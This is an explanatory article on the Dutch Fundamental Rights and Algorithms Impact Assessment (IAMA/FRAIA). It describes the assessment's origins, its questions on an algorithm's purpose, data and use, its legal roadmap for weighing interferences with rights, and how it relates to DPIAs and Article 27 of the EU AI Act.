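# The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA/FRAIA): structure and method

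## What the assessment is and where it came from

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA; in Dutch the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes, or IAMA) is a set of questions that a team discusses before an organisation, usually a Dutch public body, starts using an algorithm. A project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer form the core of the team. With other colleagues, they work out why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and rules go into it, how staff will act on its results, and which fundamental rights it might restrict. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the assessment for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations in 2021, and a revised version appeared in February 2026.

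The team writes down its answers as it goes, along with the main considerations and choices behind them. At the end it drafts advice on whether to use the algorithm and, if so, on what conditions. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the text of version 2, leaves the decision to the responsible official or politician, who can approve the advice and must accept or reject any residual risk (the risk that remains after all planned mitigating measures). The organisation keeps the completed document on file as an account of how it reached its decision.

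In FRAIA, "algorithm" covers AI systems and also software that follows rules civil servants wrote by hand. Gerards and colleagues intend FRAIA for high-risk AI systems, as defined in the EU's AI Act of 2024, and for what the Dutch government calls "impactful algorithms". An algorithm is impactful if it has direct legal consequences for people or organisations, or if it influences how the government categorises a person or group. A simple scoring rule that sorts benefit claimants into "check" and "do not check" would qualify, even though few people would call it AI. FRAIA suits generative AI less well. Generative AI nearly always runs on a model trained by an outside supplier, so the team doing the assessment usually cannot find out what the training data were or what bias the model carries. A general-purpose system also rarely has the single clear purpose that the assessment presupposes.

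Data School, the Utrecht University group that helped to write FRAIA, says on its page *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* that companies can use the assessment too. The group trains organisations' staff to lead sessions and also hires out moderators. It has worked mostly with government, though, and the political arguments about whether to make the assessment compulsory have also mostly concerned government.

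### Rights, interferences and the difference from a DPIA

Dutch lawyers distinguish human rights from fundamental rights by where they are written down. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), consultants who evaluated completed FRAIAs for the ministry, describe human rights as those that every person has regardless of nationality, sex or religion, and that states have set out in treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights. They use "fundamental rights" for those in a national constitution. The tool's Dutch title uses the word for human rights and its English title uses "fundamental rights", but the assessment covers both, as well as the rights in the EU Charter. These rights include privacy, equal treatment, freedom of expression and freedom of movement.

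An interference is any restriction of one of these rights. Most government activity interferes with somebody's rights in some way, and an interference is unlawful only if the government cannot justify it. Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible*, a news item about version 1, gives the example of the Dutch coronavirus entry pass, which restricted people's freedom of movement, a restriction that counted as justified because it served public health. A team doing a FRAIA has to reason about its algorithm in the same way, following the steps in Part 4, which lead up to a test of proportionality.

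Before FRAIA existed, many public bodies already carried out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires a DPIA when an organisation wants to process personal data in a way that creates a high risk for the people concerned. A DPIA focuses on what data the organisation collects and why, how long it keeps the data, and who can see it. Blijden and colleagues note that a fundamental rights assessment also covers harm from sources other than data processing.

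Suppose a municipality wants a model to choose which welfare recipients get a home visit. In a DPIA, its staff would examine whether they may combine the necessary files and how they will secure them. In a FRAIA, they would also have to ask whether the visits will fall more heavily on people of one ethnic background, how a visit affects a household's privacy, and whether a resident can contest being picked. If the municipality used only neighbourhood averages and no personal data, it might not need a DPIA, but residents of a neighbourhood with a bad score would still be affected.

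The DPIA and the FRAIA overlap somewhat. The GDPR refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", so a thorough DPIA can also cover discrimination. For some algorithms, a public body will want to do both. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, a 2026 annex to a letter to parliament, points out that a DPIA is compulsory whenever an agency processes personal data for automated risk selection, which means using software to pick out the cases that deserve a closer look. The ministry published guidance in January 2023 on doing a DPIA and a FRAIA together, and is now updating it.

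### The benefits scandal and the commission

FRAIA was developed in the aftermath of the childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare support. Algorithms played a part, and Utrecht University describes the result as racial profiling. The university presented FRAIA as a way to help prevent a repetition, because officials who had to consider an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and effects on people before using it would have a chance to notice what the tax authority had missed or ignored.

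Amnesty International published a report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, in October 2021. Like the Dutch Data Protection Authority before it, Amnesty concluded that the tax authority had violated people's privacy, and added that the discriminatory algorithms had violated human rights. It also thought the government's remedies were inadequate, because officials still had no duty to map human rights risks in advance, supervision of algorithms was too weak, and agencies could keep the workings of their algorithms secret. Amnesty wanted a binding human rights test, both before a system was designed and while it was in use. FRAIA was roughly this kind of test, but the ministry had not made it binding.

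The ministry had asked four people at Utrecht University to develop the assessment. Janneke Gerards is a lawyer and was the university's professor of fundamental rights. Media scholar Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Iris Muis and Arthur Vankan came from Utrecht Data School (now Data School), which had spent several years discussing the ethics of data projects with Dutch public bodies. Their mix of backgrounds shows in the assessment, which is part legal test and part guided conversation. Muis said of the conversation, "IT, data managers, lawyers, really everyone involved needs to be at the table." There had been no overview of the existing Dutch rules and guidelines on algorithms, and Muis described FRAIA as a structure for organising them so that a team could go through them one by one.

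### DEDA, the earlier method

The conversational side had a predecessor in the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), a method for discussing the ethics of a data project in a group. According to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School develops Data Ethics Decision Aid*, Aline Franzke and Schäfer developed it with data analysts from the City of Utrecht. The university thought data analysts needed such help partly because of a case in Michigan. The unemployment agency there had used software that wrongly identified people as receiving benefits illegally, which clearly resembles the Dutch scandal.

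In their January 2021 journal article *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, Franzke, Muis and Schäfer write that the method was developed iteratively from 2016 to 2018. They list its early users as various Dutch municipalities, the association of Dutch municipalities and the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department. In *Data Ethics Decision Aid*, a message to fellow internet researchers about the article, the makers explained that their fieldwork on how municipalities handled data had led them to a procedure in which people deliberate about an actual case.

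A DEDA session takes place around an A0 poster (about 84 by 119 centimetres) printed with clusters of questions. The *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (Data School, Utrecht University, 2026) gives the current instructions. The organiser picks a real project with potential ethical pitfalls, invites four to eight people from different disciplines for each poster, and sets aside three to four hours. Someone summarises the case so that everybody starts with the same information. The group then works through the clusters, writes its answers on notes and sticks them on the poster. In an earlier edition of the poster, *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* (Utrecht Data School, 2022), the group appoints one person to record the answers and create an action item for every question that nobody can answer during the session.

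The handbook starts with the technical questions, which cover data sources, algorithms, anonymisation, visualisation, and access to and reuse of the data. Under data sources, for example, participants consider whether an apparently neutral characteristic could stand in for a protected one. The handbook lists low literacy as a proxy for a person's origin. Under algorithms, they discuss how freely an employee can depart from the output, because people tend to accept a computer's answer too easily ("automation bias"). A group can skip technical questions that do not yet apply to its project but is expected to return to them later.

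The societal questions deal with privacy, bias, transparent communication, organisation and future scenarios. The handbook advises participants to take gut feelings about possible discrimination seriously and look into them, since even an unfounded suspicion is often a good indication of how outsiders will see the algorithm. In the last part of the poster, the group considers which values matter to the organisation and to the participants, and uses them to decide what to pay attention to and which obstacles to remove. If the project turns out to process personal data in a way that poses a high risk to the people concerned, the handbook directs the organisation to a DPIA.

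Like DEDA, FRAIA has a small mixed group work through a real case with a discussion leader and record its answers and reasons in writing. Version 1's literature list does not name DEDA, but the two tools share contributors. The 2022 poster credits Schäfer, Franzke and Muis with the concept of DEDA, and Schäfer and Muis co-wrote FRAIA's first version with two others. Julia Straatman, an editor of the 2026 DEDA handbook, also co-wrote FRAIA's version 2. Given this overlap in people and method, FRAIA was very probably designed with DEDA in mind, though it is harder to establish how much was consciously carried over.

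DEDA has no legal test. The handbook mentions the law, mainly the GDPR, but the closing judgement depends on the values of the participants and their organisation. Two municipalities with different priorities could follow the method faithfully on the same project and come to opposite conclusions. A fundamental right, however, protects a resident whether or not the municipality ranks it among its values. FRAIA's Part 4 adds a legal test, in which the team has to identify which rights the algorithm affects and then establish whether the law allows the interference. Gerards and colleagues call a lawyer who can research fundamental rights indispensable for this part.

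### Two versions, and who must use them

Version 1 dates from 2021, and an English edition followed in March 2022. *Responsible AI innovation in the public sector* (Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst, 2025) reports that interest among public bodies has grown since then. Version 2, developed by Utrecht University and the research firm Dialogic and written by Gerards, Muis, Straatman, Vankan and Max Boiten, appeared in mid-February 2026. It simplifies the questions, moves much of the explanation into a separate guidance document, and marks the questions that correspond to the AI Act. *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (Digital Government, 2026), a notice on a Dutch government site, attributes these changes to feedback from users and experience with real cases. Organisations that had completed version 1 for an algorithm do not have to redo the work.

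No Dutch statute requires public bodies to use FRAIA, although parliament has twice asked for such a requirement. In 2022 the House of Representatives adopted a motion by Kauthar Bouchallikh of the green party GroenLinks and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66, which called on the government to make FRAIA compulsory before the use of any algorithm that evaluates people or helps to make decisions about them. The headline of PONT Data&Privacy's *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022) overstated the result, because a motion in the Dutch parliament is a request to the government and creates no duty for anyone else. A narrower motion in 2023 asked that central government enter all its high-risk algorithms in the public Algorithm Register and subject them to a FRAIA. That year Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation,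 promised the Senate that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of their AI.

The government has done much less than the 2022 motion asked. *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (Dutch Ministry of the Interior, 2025), a letter to the Senate from a later state secretary, Van Marum, sets out the government's position at the end of 2025. Central government agreed in 2022 to map the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, but departments may use FRAIA "or a comparable instrument" for this, such as the AI Impact Assessment of the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management. Beyond that, public bodies are themselves responsible for using algorithms properly. The Interior Ministry recommends FRAIA and encourages them to publish the results in the register. Van Marum added that the ministry was exploring a more binding duty for specific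 types of algorithm, and promised to tell the Senate before the end of 2026 whether it would introduce one.

A legal obligation is coming instead from Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires certain organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The amended text, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services when they use AI for purposes that Annex III lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation, such as a bank or an insurer, that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The Act does not prescribe FRAIA, but version 2 is one way to do the assessment, and it marks the questions whose answers correspond to the elements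 in Article 27.

The duty was to begin in August 2026, and Dutch documents from before that summer still give that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the new date. Systems already on the market or in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 in any case. A Dutch agency with an older high-risk system could therefore go nearly four more years without a legal duty to assess it. Article 27 will never apply to impactful algorithms that are not AI, and a Dutch obligation would make the most difference for those.

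The same regulation changed how the Article 27 assessment relates to the DPIA. Where a DPIA already covers part of what Article 27 requires, the organisation may refer to the relevant passages or copy them in. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, must also supply a template questionnaire, which the Dutch ministry expected in mid-2026. The Commission has published a draft and invited comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

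After the assessment, an organisation must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submit the completed EU template. Gerards and colleagues wrote version 2 of FRAIA before this template existed, so they could match their questions only to the wording of Article 27. A team that has finished a FRAIA will therefore still have to fill in the template. The ministry is building an online version of FRAIA that it wants to combine, where possible, with the template and its DPIA form, so that public bodies do not repeat work.

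## The questions on purpose, data, algorithm and use

The team works through the algorithm's purpose (Part 1), its data and rules (Part 2) and its use (Part 3) before it reaches fundamental rights in Part 4. Gerards and colleagues put the purpose first because the team needs those answers at every later stage. For instance, it cannot judge whether an error rate is acceptable without knowing what the algorithm is for. The order also saves work, since the clearest reasons for abandoning a project come up in Part 1, before anyone has spent hours on training data. A team that has written down its aim will also find it harder to change that aim later to fit whatever the algorithm does well.

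### Part 1: why

In version 2, the team begins with the problem the algorithm should solve (question 1.1.1) and the aim it should achieve (1.1.2). Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) warn against broad aims in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, the guidance that accompanies version 2. "Protecting national security" is too vague on its own, and a team should add something like automatically mapping indicators of terrorism risk at particular locations. Saving money can also be an aim, for example by using text analysis to reduce a department's workload enough that it needs four fewer full-time staff the next year. Where possible, the team puts a number on the aim, because it will later have to measure the algorithm's performance against it. Most projects have several aims, so the team also ranks them and notes which ones the organisation could accept achieving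 only in part.

The municipality that wants a model to choose welfare recipients for home visits might first state its aim as "combating fraud". A more useful aim would be "finding as many incorrect payments as last year with half the visits", because staff could check it against results after a year. This wording also shows that the project has two aims, accuracy of payments and efficiency, which may conflict.

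Next, the team lists up to six public values that the algorithm may promote and up to six that it may harm (1.2.1 and 1.2.2). Public values are broad goods such as equality, security, solidarity and the efficient use of public money, and include fundamental rights. The English edition of version 1, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), advises the team only to note any conflict between values at this stage and to weigh it later. In version 2, the team returns to both lists in Part 3, when it describes the effects on people. The cross-references there are mistakenly swapped, so question 3.5.2, on harmful effects, points to the promoted values and question 3.5.3, on benefits, points to the harmed ones.

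At three points in Part 1, the answer can rule out the algorithm altogether:

- **Prohibited AI (1.3.1).** Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain systems, including some that manipulate people or exploit their age, disability or poverty in harmful ways, and some that score people on their behaviour. If the algorithm is one of these, the organisation may not use it and the team can stop.
- **No adequate legal basis (1.3.2).** If the algorithm is likely to intervene in people's lives or freedom, a law must describe the task it serves in concrete and clear terms. For interferences with rights in the Dutch constitution, this often has to be an act of parliament. In other cases a lower regulation may be enough. An algorithm for purely internal processes, with no direct effect on people, needs no legal basis.
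- **Unsecured responsibilities (1.4).** The team records who is responsible for developing, using and maintaining the algorithm, and who is ultimately accountable. If the organisation cannot secure these responsibilities sufficiently, it may not use the algorithm.

Version 1 had a stricter legal requirement, under which the team had to find a legal basis that explicitly and clearly allowed the use of an algorithm and made that use foreseeable. In version 2, the law only has to describe the task or process in which the algorithm plays a part. A statute that requires municipalities to check people's entitlement to welfare but doesn't mention algorithms would probably meet the version 2 requirement but might well have failed the one in version 1.

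The condition on responsibilities leaves more to the team's judgement, because the guidance sets no threshold for "sufficiently". According to the guidance, a list of names is not enough, because colleagues change jobs and departments reorganise. The team also sketches an exit strategy (1.4.3) for when the algorithm no longer works or is no longer needed. Organisations sometimes feel they have put too much into a project to stop, and keep spending public money on an inaccurate system. A rough outline is enough at this stage.

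### Part 2: what

Version 1 divided this part into the data ("input") and the algorithm ("throughput", meaning whatever happens to the data between input and result). Version 2 combines the two and begins with the type of algorithm (2.1.1), since the type determines which questions come next. If the team has no idea yet what type it will use, it puts the FRAIA on hold until it has at least a few candidates.

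FRAIA mainly distinguishes rule-based algorithms, which it calls "non-self-learning", from self-learning ones. In a rule-based algorithm, people decide what the computer must do. An expert might specify, for example, that a file with more than three administrative errors in the past year needs further investigation. The algorithm is still rule-based if the expert took the number three from a statistical analysis, as long as a person set the rule. A self-learning algorithm finds patterns itself, for instance by comparing past cases of fraud with honest ones.

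For a rule-based algorithm, the team examines how people arrived at the rules and what assumptions they contain (2.2A). Version 1 suggested asking whether experts agree on the rules and whether that expertise will still be available. For a self-learning algorithm, the team examines where the training and test data came from, how reliable they are and whether they represent the people on whom the organisation will use the algorithm (2.2B). Developers must keep the test data separate from the training data so that the test shows how the algorithm performs on new cases.

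Bias can enter either type. Gerards and colleagues describe an organisation that estimates people's risk of becoming unfit for work from interruptions in their careers. Women would score higher, partly because they take longer leave when they have children. The interruptions are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk, but they partly measure something else. Data collection can also cause bias. An online survey leaves out people with poor digital skills, who may still face decisions based on it.

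Balanced data do not solve every such problem. In another example from the guidance, developers trained an algorithm on equal numbers of pictures of huskies and wolves. It learned to tell them apart by the background, snow or grass, rather than by the animals. A model for home visits could similarly learn where inspectors used to go, if they had mostly visited certain neighbourhoods. The team would notice this only by comparing the old files with the whole population of welfare recipients.

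The team also considers whether the algorithm needs all its data. Extra data may improve performance slightly but make the result harder to explain, and the GDPR forbids using more personal data than necessary. The team then repeats the questions about quality and bias for the data the algorithm will receive in daily use (2.3), which can differ from the training data. If the organisation bought the algorithm, it needs the supplier's instructions for use, which should describe the algorithm's intended context. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a system outside that context takes over the supplier's responsibility for showing that the system works well enough.

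Some systems chain several algorithms, so that one calculates an indicator for the next. In that case the team answers Part 2 separately for each algorithm, starting with the last in the chain because it is closest to the aim. The team answers the other parts for the system as a whole.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

In questions 2.4.1 to 2.4.3, the team chooses a measure of quality, decides what score is good enough and works out the consequences of errors. An algorithm with a yes-or-no result can wrongly flag a case (a false positive) or miss one (a false negative). The guidance explains these terms with an algorithm that checks whether people have paid their traffic fines. Its table swaps the two names, but the list underneath uses them correctly. Accuracy, the simplest measure of quality, is the proportion of cases with a correct result.

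Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a fatal disease. A system that labels everyone healthy is right about the 9,900 healthy people, so its accuracy is 99%, but it misses all 100 patients. A second system finds 90 of the patients but wrongly flags 500 healthy people. It is right about 90 + 9,400 = 9,490 people, so its accuracy is 94.9%.

| | Clears everyone | Flags 590 people |
|---|---|---|
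| Patients found | 0 | 90 |
| Patients missed | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 0 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.9% |
| Recall (share of patients found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who are ill) | not defined | about 15% |

Gerards and colleagues mention recall and precision as measures for algorithms that sort cases into categories. Which matters more depends on what the organisation does with the result. Doctors can give the 500 healthy people a second test. If a tax office suspected 590 parents of fraud and 500 of them were innocent, the low precision would be much more serious. The team has to judge this for its own case, and FRAIA does not prescribe a minimum score.

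For an algorithm that predicts a number, the team compares the consequences of predicting too high and too low. A municipality that underestimates how many residents will need social support may have to turn people away, while an overestimate mainly ties up money. In either case, the guidance recommends thinking about errors beforehand, because staff may never see them afterwards. For example, an official who receives only the files an algorithm selected does not know which ones it wrongly left out.

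Version 1 had separate questions on how accurate the algorithm was, how developers tested it and how often it was wrong. In version 2, the team states its measure and the score it would accept, but Part 2 does not explicitly require the score that the algorithm achieved. This makes sense for an algorithm that does not exist yet, but a team with a finished one could answer every question in Part 2 without reporting the achieved score, which a reader would most want to know.

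### Part 3: how

Part 3 is based on the premise that unwanted effects come from how an organisation uses an algorithm and the decisions it bases on the results, not from the algorithm by itself. The municipality could give the same list of names to a debt counsellor or to a fraud inspector, with very different consequences for the people on it. So the team describes the whole process and the decisions that follow from the output (3.1.1), and also when, how often and where the organisation will use the algorithm.

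It also covers side effects on other processes (3.1.5). Several Dutch municipalities introduced cars that scan number plates to check parking. The scanners could not recognise a disabled person's parking card behind the windscreen, so municipalities set up databases in which cardholders had to register their number plates. Each municipality had its own database and rules, so a driver with a disability who visited several towns had to deal with all of them. Gerards and colleagues conclude that the scan cars had in effect moved an administrative burden from the municipality to a group that already faced a lot of bureaucracy.

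Questions 3.2.1 and 3.2.2 cover the employees who work with the output and whether they can depart from it. Employees need the knowledge to understand the result and a real opportunity to intervene, not just a symbolic role. Version 1 warned of "anchoring", people's tendency to hold on to the first information they receive even when later information contradicts it. For example, an inspector who sees a high risk score before opening the file may read the file differently. The team also considers whether staff will lose skills (3.2.4), as lawyers might if software did all their searching.

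The guidance on communication (3.3) distinguishes transparency, which concerns technical information, from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand what the algorithm does. Regulators usually want the technical details, while residents are more likely to want a plain account of how the algorithm leads to a decision and to know where to take their questions. Simplifying an explanation removes detail, and too little detail can make people suspicious, so an organisation may need different explanations for different readers.

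The team plans monitoring (3.4) before the algorithm goes into use because attention tends to fade afterwards, while the data and circumstances keep changing. It decides how to check the algorithm and what to do if a risk becomes real. It also arranges easy ways for employees and the public to report problems. Residents affected by a decision can already object and appeal, and every public body must have a complaints procedure. These routes seldom suit employees, who work with the algorithm regularly and may be the first to notice a problem.

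Question 3.4.4 is about function creep, which is when an algorithm gradually comes to be used for purposes other than the original one. In the guidance's example, an office installs entry gates for security and later uses the records to see who arrives late. The earlier checks covered only security, so nobody has assessed the new use. A precise aim in Part 1 gives the organisation something to compare later uses with.

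At the end of Part 3, the team lists the people and groups whom the algorithm affects, and the harm and benefit to each (3.5). It pays extra attention to historically vulnerable groups and to combinations of characteristics. For example, a face recognition system that works less well on dark skin and on women will disadvantage dark-skinned women most. The team also records whether those affected have a say and whether they can opt out. Question 3.5.6 also covers effects beyond the single algorithm. One government chatbot may do little harm, but if chatbots replaced every counter and telephone line, many people would find the government harder to reach. The team uses these answers again when it weighs interests at the end of the assessment.

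### What changed between the versions

Digital Government describes version 2 as a simplification, yet it has more numbered questions than version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 (why) | 8 | 9 |
| Part 2 (what) | 23 | 18 |
| Part 3 (how) | 19 | 25 |
| Part 4 (fundamental rights) | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 57 | 68 |

Version 2 also has a closing part with three tasks, lettered A to C. A team assessing a single algorithm does not have to answer all 68 questions. The team skips four if the algorithm is purely rule-based or three if it is purely self-learning, and may skip another nine in Part 4 if existing legislation or case law settles the matter. The minimum is therefore 55 questions, about as many as in version 1.

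The totals are only a rough guide to the work involved, because one numbered question may contain several. Question 1.1.1 of version 1, for example, required a team to explain its proposal, the problem, what prompted it and why an algorithm was needed. The main simplification is in the layout. Most of the explanation has been moved out of the document, which has shrunk from 99 pages to 52. Blijden and colleagues, who had finished their draft evaluation of version 1 before version 2 came out, recommended a shorter tool with more emphasis on Part 4. Version 2 does put more emphasis on Part 4, but it is no shorter by number of questions.

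In Parts 1 to 3, version 2 adds questions on topics including prohibited AI, function creep, opt-outs and the loss of staff skills. It drops those on archiving rules, visualising results and the powers of auditors. In version 1, the first question included why the problem needs an algorithm at all. In version 2, the team compares types of algorithm in Part 2 but does not consider doing without one until question 4.5.1, which it may skip. The closing part also covers whether the algorithm is necessary, but by then the team has usually spent several hours on the details of a particular one.

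### The match with Article 27

Article 27(1) of the AI Act lists six elements that a fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. The guidance links them to five groups of questions in Parts 1 and 3, and the wording of the individual questions suggests that they match the elements as follows.

| Article 27(1) | Required content | Questions in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which the organisation will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | 1.1.2, 3.1.1 |
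| (b) | The period and frequency of use | 3.1.2, 3.1.3 |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | 3.5.1 |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them | 3.5.2 |
| (e) | How human oversight will work | 3.2.1, 3.2.2 |
| (f) | Measures if the risks become real, including internal governance and complaints | 3.4.1, 3.4.2, 3.4.3 |

Eleven of the 68 questions cover the core of all six elements. For a high-risk system, some of the answers need more detail. Under 3.1.1, for example, the team must also show how the process prevents use for other purposes, and under element (d) it must take account of the information from the supplier. None of the six elements requires the organisation to decide whether its aim justifies the harm. A team that answered only these eleven questions might satisfy the list in Article 27 without reaching the legal test in Part 4.

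### General-purpose and generative AI

A team assessing a general-purpose chatbot needs one clear aim in 1.1.2 against which to measure the chatbot's performance in Part 2 and its effects in Part 3. Gerards and colleagues therefore advise the team to formulate concrete use cases before starting, each with its own aim. For example, the team could assess "summarising letters of objection for the official who handles them", but "helping staff with text" would be too vague. The team should also discuss how to keep employees to the chosen uses.

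This last task may be the hardest. *Veelgestelde vragen Generatieve AI compliance* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, March 2026), a set of answers for Dutch civil servants, describes a system for drafting replies to job applicants. An employee could easily ask it for an opinion of the candidate as well, which would turn an ordinary use of AI into a high-risk one. The organisation might then count as the system's provider under the AI Act and take on much heavier duties. The same applies to VLAM-chat, a chatbot that the central government's IT service built for general, low-risk use. Each ministry that adopts it must prevent its staff from using it for high-risk purposes, for instance through clear instructions and training.

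A team assessing generative AI can answer little of 2.2B because it usually cannot see the training data. The guidance advises the team to assume that the model is biased and to study its output. For instance, the team can test whether an image generator shows nurses as women and builders as men. Questions 2.4.1 to 2.4.3 then matter more. Reviewers can mark a sample of a chatbot's answers as right or wrong, or as helpful or unhelpful, and count the errors much as they would for any other yes-or-no result.

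Such a count applies only to the conditions of the test. Van Ham and colleagues point out that whether a summary is good enough depends on the difficulty of the text, the wording of the request, the model, the user's knowledge and what the user does with the result. They expect organisations to do this testing themselves for now, so a small municipality that buys a chatbot needs people who can design a test as well as people who can discuss one.

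## The roadmap for weighing interferences with fundamental rights

European law allows governments to restrict most fundamental rights under certain conditions. Articles 8 to 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect private life, religion, expression, and freedom of assembly and association. A restriction must have a legal basis, serve one of the aims listed in the relevant article, and be "necessary in a democratic society", which courts take to require proportionality. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter, which binds national authorities when they implement EU law, sets similar conditions for restricting any Charter right. It also requires restrictions to respect the "essence" of the right, so some are unlawful however good the reasons for them.

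Part 4 of FRAIA, the fundamental-rights roadmap, turns these conditions into steps a team can follow. Version 1 has seven steps, and version 2 covers the same material in a different order.

| Step in version 1 | What the team establishes | Legal condition | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental right | Which rights the algorithm affects | Whether there is an interference | 4.1 |
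| 2. Specific legislation | Whether a more detailed law applies | The conditions in that law | 4.2 |
| 3. Seriousness | How strict the later steps must be | Strictness of the proportionality test | 4.3 |
| 4. Objectives | What the algorithm is for | Legitimate aim | 1.1.2, again in 4.4.1 |
| 5. Suitability | Whether it will achieve its aims | Proportionality | 4.4 |
| 6. Necessity and subsidiarity | Whether less intrusive means would do | Proportionality | 4.5 |
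| 7. Balancing | Whether the aims outweigh the harm | Proportionality | Closing part |

The roadmap leaves out the legal basis because the team has already dealt with it in Part 1.

The steps do not match the law perfectly. Under the Convention, the economic well-being of the country can justify restricting privacy (Article 8), but it is not among the aims listed in Articles 9 to 11. Version 1 requires a legitimate aim, but in step 4 the team only copies its aims from Part 1 and does not compare them with the Convention's lists. Part 4 of version 2 has no question about legitimacy. Neither version has a question about the essence of a right, so a team could accept a very serious interference for compelling reasons when the Charter would forbid it outright, unless the team's lawyer notices the problem.

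### Finding the rights at stake

Both versions include a list of rights in four clusters to help teams with the first step. The list in version 2 has 30 numbered entries, most with several aspects.

| Cluster | Entries | Core values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights relating to the person | 10 | Dignity, autonomy, integrity, identity | Data protection, family life, a minimum income |
| Freedom rights | 6 | The same values, plus pluralism and democracy | Expression, religion, demonstration |
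| Equality rights | 8 | Equal worth, protection from arbitrary treatment | Bans on direct and indirect discrimination |
| Procedural rights | 6 | Fairness, openness | Good administration, access to a court |

Nearly every algorithm raises issues of equal treatment, data protection and procedural rights, so the team always checks these. Many algorithms sort people into categories, which means treating them differently, and most use personal data. People who cannot find out how an algorithm influenced a decision against them will struggle to contest it. As a rule of thumb, Gerards and colleagues suggest adding one or two other rights that fit the policy area. An algorithm that searches social media for calls to riot would affect freedom of expression and the freedom to demonstrate, while one that helps set fines could affect the right to property.

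In version 2, the team also notes which rights the algorithm might protect. For example, software that distinguishes carefully between families' needs for social support could strengthen their right to family life, even though it profiles them. The team starts with a broad brainstorm (4.1.1) and then keeps only the rights the algorithm will realistically affect (4.1.2). The team may drop one of the three standard rights if it has already taken strong measures, for instance against bias. This keeps the assessment manageable, but an overconfident answer in Part 2 could remove discrimination from the legal test.

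A few rights on the list, such as the prohibition of torture, allow no restriction at all. The tables do not mark them.

### How serious the interference is

The seriousness of an interference depends on how important the affected aspect of the right is and how far the algorithm restricts it. To judge importance, the team considers how close that aspect is to the right's core, which is the basic reason for protecting the right. The core of privacy is autonomy and dignity. Sexual identity and bodily integrity are close to this core, while the freedom to choose a cycling route to work is far from it. For freedom of expression, political speech is close to the core and advertising is further away.

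Version 1 grades an interference as red (serious), yellow (medium) or green (light). The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations illustrates these grades with measures against the coronavirus, taking full freedom of movement as the core. A lockdown that fines people for going out unless it is strictly necessary is red. A partial lockdown with fines for some violations, such as holding meetings, is yellow, and a duty to report an event is green. Urgent advice to wear a face mask does not count as an interference.

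In version 2, the team grades importance (4.3.1) and extent (4.3.2) separately before combining them (4.3.3), and the labels "serious", "medium" and "light" replace the colours. A far-reaching restriction close to the core of the right is serious, and a limited one far from the core is light. Mixed cases will often be rated medium.

Gerards and colleagues apply this to an algorithm that uses data on people's sexual behaviour to decide whether they may donate blood. Giving blood is in itself only moderately close to the core of privacy. However, donors have to disclose something intimate, and the algorithm may exclude them because of their sexual identity, so it affects an important aspect of the right. Anyone it rejects cannot donate at all, which makes the restriction far-reaching and the interference serious. They contrast this with an app that uses anonymous, aggregated data to suggest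 quiet cycling routes through a city. The app nudges people's behaviour, but the interference is light because they can easily ignore it and a choice of route is not central to anyone's autonomy.

Unequal treatment is an exception to the usual method. If an algorithm disadvantages people on a protected ground such as race, sex, religion or disability, the interference is almost always serious, whatever other interests are involved. Gerards and colleagues add that risk profiling by race can practically never be justified.

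The grade determines how much the team has to prove afterwards. Suppose a municipality's inspectors find an incorrect payment in 10 of every 100 home visits, and in a small trial an algorithm raises this to 12. This modest and uncertain improvement might be enough for a light interference, but for a serious one the team would need better evidence that the algorithm works and that nothing less intrusive would work as well. In version 1, the team would also have to repeat the roadmap for any mitigating measure it chose, such as a limited trial or a regular audit, to check that the measure made the interference less serious. Remaining doubts about necessity at red or yellow would be a very good reason to abandon the algorithm.

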